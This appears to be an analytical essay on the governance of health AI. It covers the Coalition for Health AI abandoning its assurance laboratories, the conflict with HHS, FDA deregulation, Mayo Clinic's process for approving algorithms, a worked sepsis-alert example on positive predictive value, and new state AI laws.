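On 3 June Anderson told members that "the assurance labs are not dead", and he described the change as a change of name. That month CHAI named four more companies as partners, but they sold tools for managing AI inside a hospital. One, Signal1, produces reports, including CHAI's model card, on the AI its customers use. Such a tool may be very useful, but a hospital that uses it is checking its own software, and other hospitals don't automatically learn the results.

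In early 2026, Anderson called the laboratory idea a misstep, according to Fierce Healthcare. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, but "it was the post-deployment monitoring" that interested them. Yet the plan had included monitoring by the laboratories from the start, so CHAI could have kept an independent network and begun with monitoring. Instead, it chose to work with companies that help each hospital monitor its own tools, and so gave up most of the independence and the shared reports.

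### The attack from HHS

In October 2025 HHS publicly turned against CHAI. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner, wrote *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again* for the Washington Examiner. They accused the Biden administration of handing a regulator's duties to a group that large technology companies and hospital systems had built and funded. They wrote that HHS would not let CHAI act as an "implicitly government-backed regulator" or make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, praised the article and warned of a "regulatory cartel".

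O'Neill and Makary were wrong to write that Biden's HHS had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups. CHAI never had that power, and it certified its first tester four months after Biden left office. Their criticism of the officials on CHAI's board was better founded, since the two served there while HHS was developing plans for outside audits of AI, although neither had a vote and both had left more than a year earlier. They also had a fair point that voters can punish a government for a bad regulator but cannot hold a private coalition accountable.

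Anderson told members in a letter that "CHAI has no regulatory mission or role," according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review. He offered to meet O'Neill's office and said CHAI's strategy fitted the administration's AI plan. His denial was accurate about CHAI's legal powers but did not address O'Neill's worry that start-ups might feel they had to join to compete, which could happen without any such powers.

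Amazon and Microsoft, both founding partners, then left the coalition. Neither publicly blamed the attack, though the timing makes a connection likely. Anderson said that no health care providers had left.

### Practical and political causes

CHAI had abandoned the laboratories months before the October attack, so the attack cannot have caused their failure. Practical problems are enough to explain much of it. Members had not settled who would pay, developers had little reason to risk a bad result, and hospitals could not learn from a national test how a model would perform on their own patients. Hospitals were also struggling to oversee the software they had already bought.

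Politics probably mattered earlier and less visibly. Most likely the laboratories lacked a market, and the best chance of creating one was a federal rule that gave vendors a reason to get tested. The January 2025 plan had raised that possibility, but after the election CHAI could no longer count on it under an administration hostile to Biden's AI policy. Anderson's explanation, that CHAI simply listened to its members, leaves this out. He had good reason to prefer that explanation, since he was still trying to work with the new administration.

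Anderson made the public replies about the collapse. Halamka, who chaired the board and co-wrote the original proposal, does not appear to have commented on it. In August 2025, he and Cerrato described the problem the laboratories were supposed to solve, writing on the Mayo Clinic Platform website that few of the algorithms hospitals were buying had been fully vetted for accuracy, bias and transparency.

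Others have taken up parts of the idea. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for predictive AI in heart disease, a smaller and better-defined project than CHAI's. The Health AI Partnership is instead helping four community health centres and a community hospital to evaluate AI themselves, as *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes. *Misaligned by design*, a proposal for the Nordic countries, borrows the American network's tests but would place them in bodies that already have a mandate, including the national medicines agencies. An agency that sells no algorithms would avoid the conflict of interest that Yoo objected to, but it would need the staff that Califf said he lacked.

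## Halamka's position in 2026

In a May 2026 KFF interview with Chip Kahn, Halamka said the FDA, then led by Marty Makary, would take "a bit of a light touch" with AI. He did not expect rigorous testing before products reached the market, so he said the choice of tools would probably fall to "the marketplace, the innovators and provider organizations".

This was a forecast, and Halamka did not say that he welcomed it. He did not object either, although in 2021 he had wanted a more demanding FDA. Kahn asked him how many of the roughly 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA would meet Mayo's own standard. Halamka gave no number and talked instead about which specialties adopt AI first. (Kahn's figure was already out of date. The American Hospital Association had told the FDA that the total was above 1,240, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted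 devices*.) When Kahn asked what regulatory structure the public needed, Halamka proposed a way to score chatbot answers and asked for nothing new from the FDA. He seems to accept light regulation and plan around it, and to be comfortable with the role it gives hospitals like his.

The FDA had already done much of the loosening for decision support software. On 6 January 2026 it updated two guidance documents, which let more products reach the market without its review, according to McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins*. The next day it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*.

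But the FDA kept some limits. It now tolerates single recommendations only where one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it left undefined, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software that estimates future heart risk from established clinical data can escape regulation, but software that predicts an imminent event cannot. A sepsis model that warns of a crisis within hours therefore appears to be a regulated device. The agency's leadership has also changed since Halamka spoke. By August, Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner, according to Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026).

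### How Mayo approves an algorithm

For every algorithm, Mayo starts with the data card and the model card. It then does what Halamka calls *qualification*, asking what would happen to a patient if the algorithm were wrong. Halamka said an algorithm that wrongly told Kahn to eat more vegetables would do him almost no harm, but one that automatically injected insulin could put him in a coma. Mayo sorts algorithms by this risk into six ranks, and approval to use them follows in "a week or two".

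Halamka did not describe the six ranks or say what evidence each one requires. The ranking protects patients if the insulin algorithm needs a clinical trial and the vegetable algorithm doesn't, but if both need only the two cards, it mostly records how dangerous a mistake would be. A week or two is long enough to read a developer's evidence or run a model on old records, but too short for a prospective study. Either Mayo expects developers of risky tools to arrive with such a study, or it approves some of those tools without one, a practice for which Halamka and Cerrato criticised the FDA in 2021.

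Halamka wants health AI to be monitored after approval the way marketed drugs are, with a check on every use for benefit and harm, followed by "constant fine tuning". As an example, he described an algorithm that Mayo set out to build in January 2020 to predict who would benefit from remote care. About 3% of patients were seeing their doctors that way at the time. By the time Mayo deployed the algorithm in March, the pandemic had pushed the figure to 93%, and the algorithm was "completely useless", a problem that no test on the January data could have revealed.

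The comparison with drugs leaves out that drug companies must also run trials before sale and report serious harms to a regulator afterwards. Halamka mentioned no outside body that sees Mayo's monitoring results. He did say, as reassurance, that he could not think of a single case at Mayo where AI runs without a human nearby.

### Does Mayo's approval carry over?

Most of Mayo's 50 or so affiliates are community hospitals, and some are small, rural critical access hospitals. Halamka said the affiliates had asked Mayo which AI to deploy. He argued that institutions that can develop and test such tools have a "societal responsibility" to spread them to those that can't. UnityPoint Health, the first member of Mayo's programme for other health systems, receives tools "developed or qualified by Mayo Clinic Platform".

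Smaller hospitals do need help overseeing AI. The surgeons' society SAGES concluded in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* that many hospitals probably lack the money and technical staff to do this alone. I. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, said in Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?* that people at major health systems had told him vetting one complex algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000. At that price, 50 hospitals vetting the same algorithm separately would spend $15 million to $25 million.

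Sharing Mayo's assessment of a product would save much of that money, but part of the assessment may not apply elsewhere. Halamka said Mayo would tell an affiliate that, among other things, the product's positive predictive value (the share of its alerts that are correct) was reasonable. That share depends heavily on how common the condition is among the patients.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose a sepsis model raises an alert for 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and for 10% of those who don't (a specificity of 90%). Suppose also that 10% of monitored patients have sepsis at a large referral centre and 2% do at a small hospital.

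| Per 1,000 patients (illustration) | Large centre | Small hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 47% | 14% |

The model performs equally well in both places by the usual measures, but nurses at the small hospital answer about six false alarms for every real case, compared with roughly one at the large centre. They may well start ignoring the alarms. The hospital could raise the risk score that triggers an alarm, but it would need a specificity of about 98% to get back to 47%, and a higher threshold usually misses more septic patients.

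These numbers also favor Mayo, because they are calculated as if sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the new hospital. Halamka's own story of the MedStar algorithms that failed six blocks away suggests that both may change.

A small hospital can use Mayo's approval to rule out bad products. Before turning on a sepsis model's alerts, it should run the model silently on its own patients and count how many alerts would have been right. This would quickly show whether there were too many false alarms, but missed cases are harder to measure. If the model caught 16 of 20 septic patients, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. Mayo could help by pooling results from similar affiliates, though Halamka did not describe this.

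False alarms also take up doctors' time. Halamka recalled meeting heads of radiology in Dublin who told him they hated AI. Even with a tool whose findings were right 95% of the time, they said, documenting why they rejected the other 5%, in case of a lawsuit, took more time than the correct findings saved. He saw this as a culture that tolerates plenty of human error but gives AI no margin of error. He has a point, but a hospital where 86% of alerts are false has a much bigger problem than those radiologists did.

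Mayo both recommends AI tools and supplies them. *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* (Vaidya and Hughes, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Mayo Clinic Platform launched a chatbot that helps clinicians with diagnosis and care decisions in more than 35 specialties. An affiliate choosing between that chatbot and a competitor's would have good reason to want an opinion from outside Mayo as well.

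### CHAI as a standard of care

Halamka hopes CHAI will give hospitals a community standard of care for evaluating algorithms, like the one malpractice law applies to doctors. He told Kahn that CHAI could bring 4,000 organisations together to agree on best practices, safeguards, standard data and model cards, and a scheme for ranking risk. He compared this with self-driving cars, where "somebody had to decide what's good enough".

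The argument works fairly well for procedure. If most hospitals asked for a model card, a hospital that bought a sepsis model without asking for one would look careless. But a coalition's agreement on a practice does not yet make it common, and a court would probably care more about what comparable hospitals do.

CHAI also has not settled how accurate an algorithm must be. At a conference, Anderson asked whether 95% accuracy would be enough for a sepsis algorithm, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

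The nearest thing to the standard Halamka described is guidance that CHAI issued in September 2025 with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

- policies and a governance structure for AI
- patient privacy and openness about AI use
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
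- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

Under the sixth element, hospitals should find out whether anyone has tested an algorithm on the populations they serve, and make sure it is suitably tuned or tested on local data. So guidance from Halamka's coalition implies that an affiliate should not rely on Mayo's approval alone.

The guidance is voluntary and does not validate tools. In 2026 the Joint Commission added a voluntary certification, which also covers organisations, not individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. CHAI published playbooks to help hospitals qualify, drawing on more than 100 health care organisations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*.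 A certified hospital could still use a sepsis model that performs poorly, though it should detect the problem sooner.

*New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026), published in JAMA, lists local validation and continuous monitoring among the guidance's core recommendations. Cohen told the Harvard Gazette that the recommendations were "pretty good" but, taken seriously, probably beyond many hospital systems. He also thought the Joint Commission might eventually make them part of accreditation, which hospitals can't easily ignore. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen warned that without a unified system for evaluating products, scattered responsibilities could widen disparities and create liability risks, according to OR Manager (2025).

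Halamka's legal argument faces a difficulty because, if local testing became the standard of care, it would protect hospitals that could afford the tests and expose those that couldn't to liability. Small hospitals might then go without AI. Cohen wanted more central evaluation and more sharing of results. Mayo's work for its affiliates partly meets that need, but hospitals outside any such network get little from it.

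Hospitals have little legal certainty in the meantime. An October 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, found that the studies it covered left legal liability, clinicians' duties, hospital governance and vendors' obligations poorly specified.

### A score for every chatbot answer

Halamka told Kahn that patients are unlikely to read a data card or a model card. Many already upload their medical records to ChatGPT or Claude and trust the replies, even false ones, because they are quick and well phrased. He therefore wants an accuracy score on each answer. One score for the whole product would not be enough, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time.

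Halamka sketched a system in which the National Library of Medicine, a federal institution, would work with companies to build a knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the links between them. Software would check each AI reply against the graph and attach a confidence level, such as 0.9 or 0.1. Halamka called this his "dream" and admitted he was being "a little bit speculative".

Such a check could catch a chatbot that invents a drug interaction, but it would be much worse at catching advice that is medically sound in general but wrong for the person asking. In the case Halamka described to Deloitte in 2023, a chatbot diagnosed a heart attack in a patient with a torn aorta. The literature would support much of what a chatbot might say about chest pain and heart attacks, so the reply could score highly while missing the torn aorta.

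A score of 0.9 would also be useful only if about nine in ten answers with that score were right, which someone would have to test. The graph would need constant revision too. Halamka said a colleague at the library had calculated that 60% of what he learned at medical school in the 1980s is now wrong.

The FDA has started to consider generative AI but has decided little. Its August 2026 discussion paper contains 26 questions and sorts tools by two criteria, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The first is how much harm a wrong output could do, which is also how Mayo ranks its algorithms. The second is how independently the software acts, from offering information to working without supervision. Both matter in the insulin example, because a wrong dose is less dangerous if a nurse has to approve it.

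The paper also raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. This is close to what Halamka wants, but Lenz notes that the FDA has been reluctant to do it in practice. Tools for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less able to recognise errors, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Halamka shares this worry, but a score would leave patients to decide what to do about a doubtful answer.

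None of this is policy yet, as the FDA stresses that its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. So far, Halamka's forecast holds for generative AI largely because the FDA has not decided how to regulate it.

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups wanted technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Healthcare Dive reported that manufacturers opposed universal post-sale requirements in a separate FDA consultation on monitoring AI devices. Halamka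 expects providers and innovators to take on the work that the FDA leaves undone, but neither group seems eager to do all of it.

### State laws

Halamka's forecast did not cover state legislation. Legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026, and by the end of July governors had signed 33 into law in 22 states, according to Manatt Health figures cited by Tanner. Anderson told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two. He feared that technology companies would decide some smaller states were "not worth it", and he hoped for an overarching federal framework. That hope does not fit easily with a future in which the marketplace decides, though Halamka has not rejected such a framework.

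A state can get involved in judging a particular tool, as Utah is doing by testing Doctronic's software, which helps renew existing prescriptions. A licensed practitioner still authorises every request in the first phase, but in April the state's medical licensing board recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Anderson considers renewals relatively low-risk, but said that a patient's latest blood tests might show that the dose should change or the drug should be stopped.

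Other states are setting up similar sandboxes, which let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, reports that Anderson sees them as a possible source of evidence and considers the lack of proof that the tools work a bigger obstacle than policy. A good result in Utah would be useful evidence for a hospital in rural Georgia, but the hospital would still have to check the tool on its own patients, as it would with one Mayo had approved.
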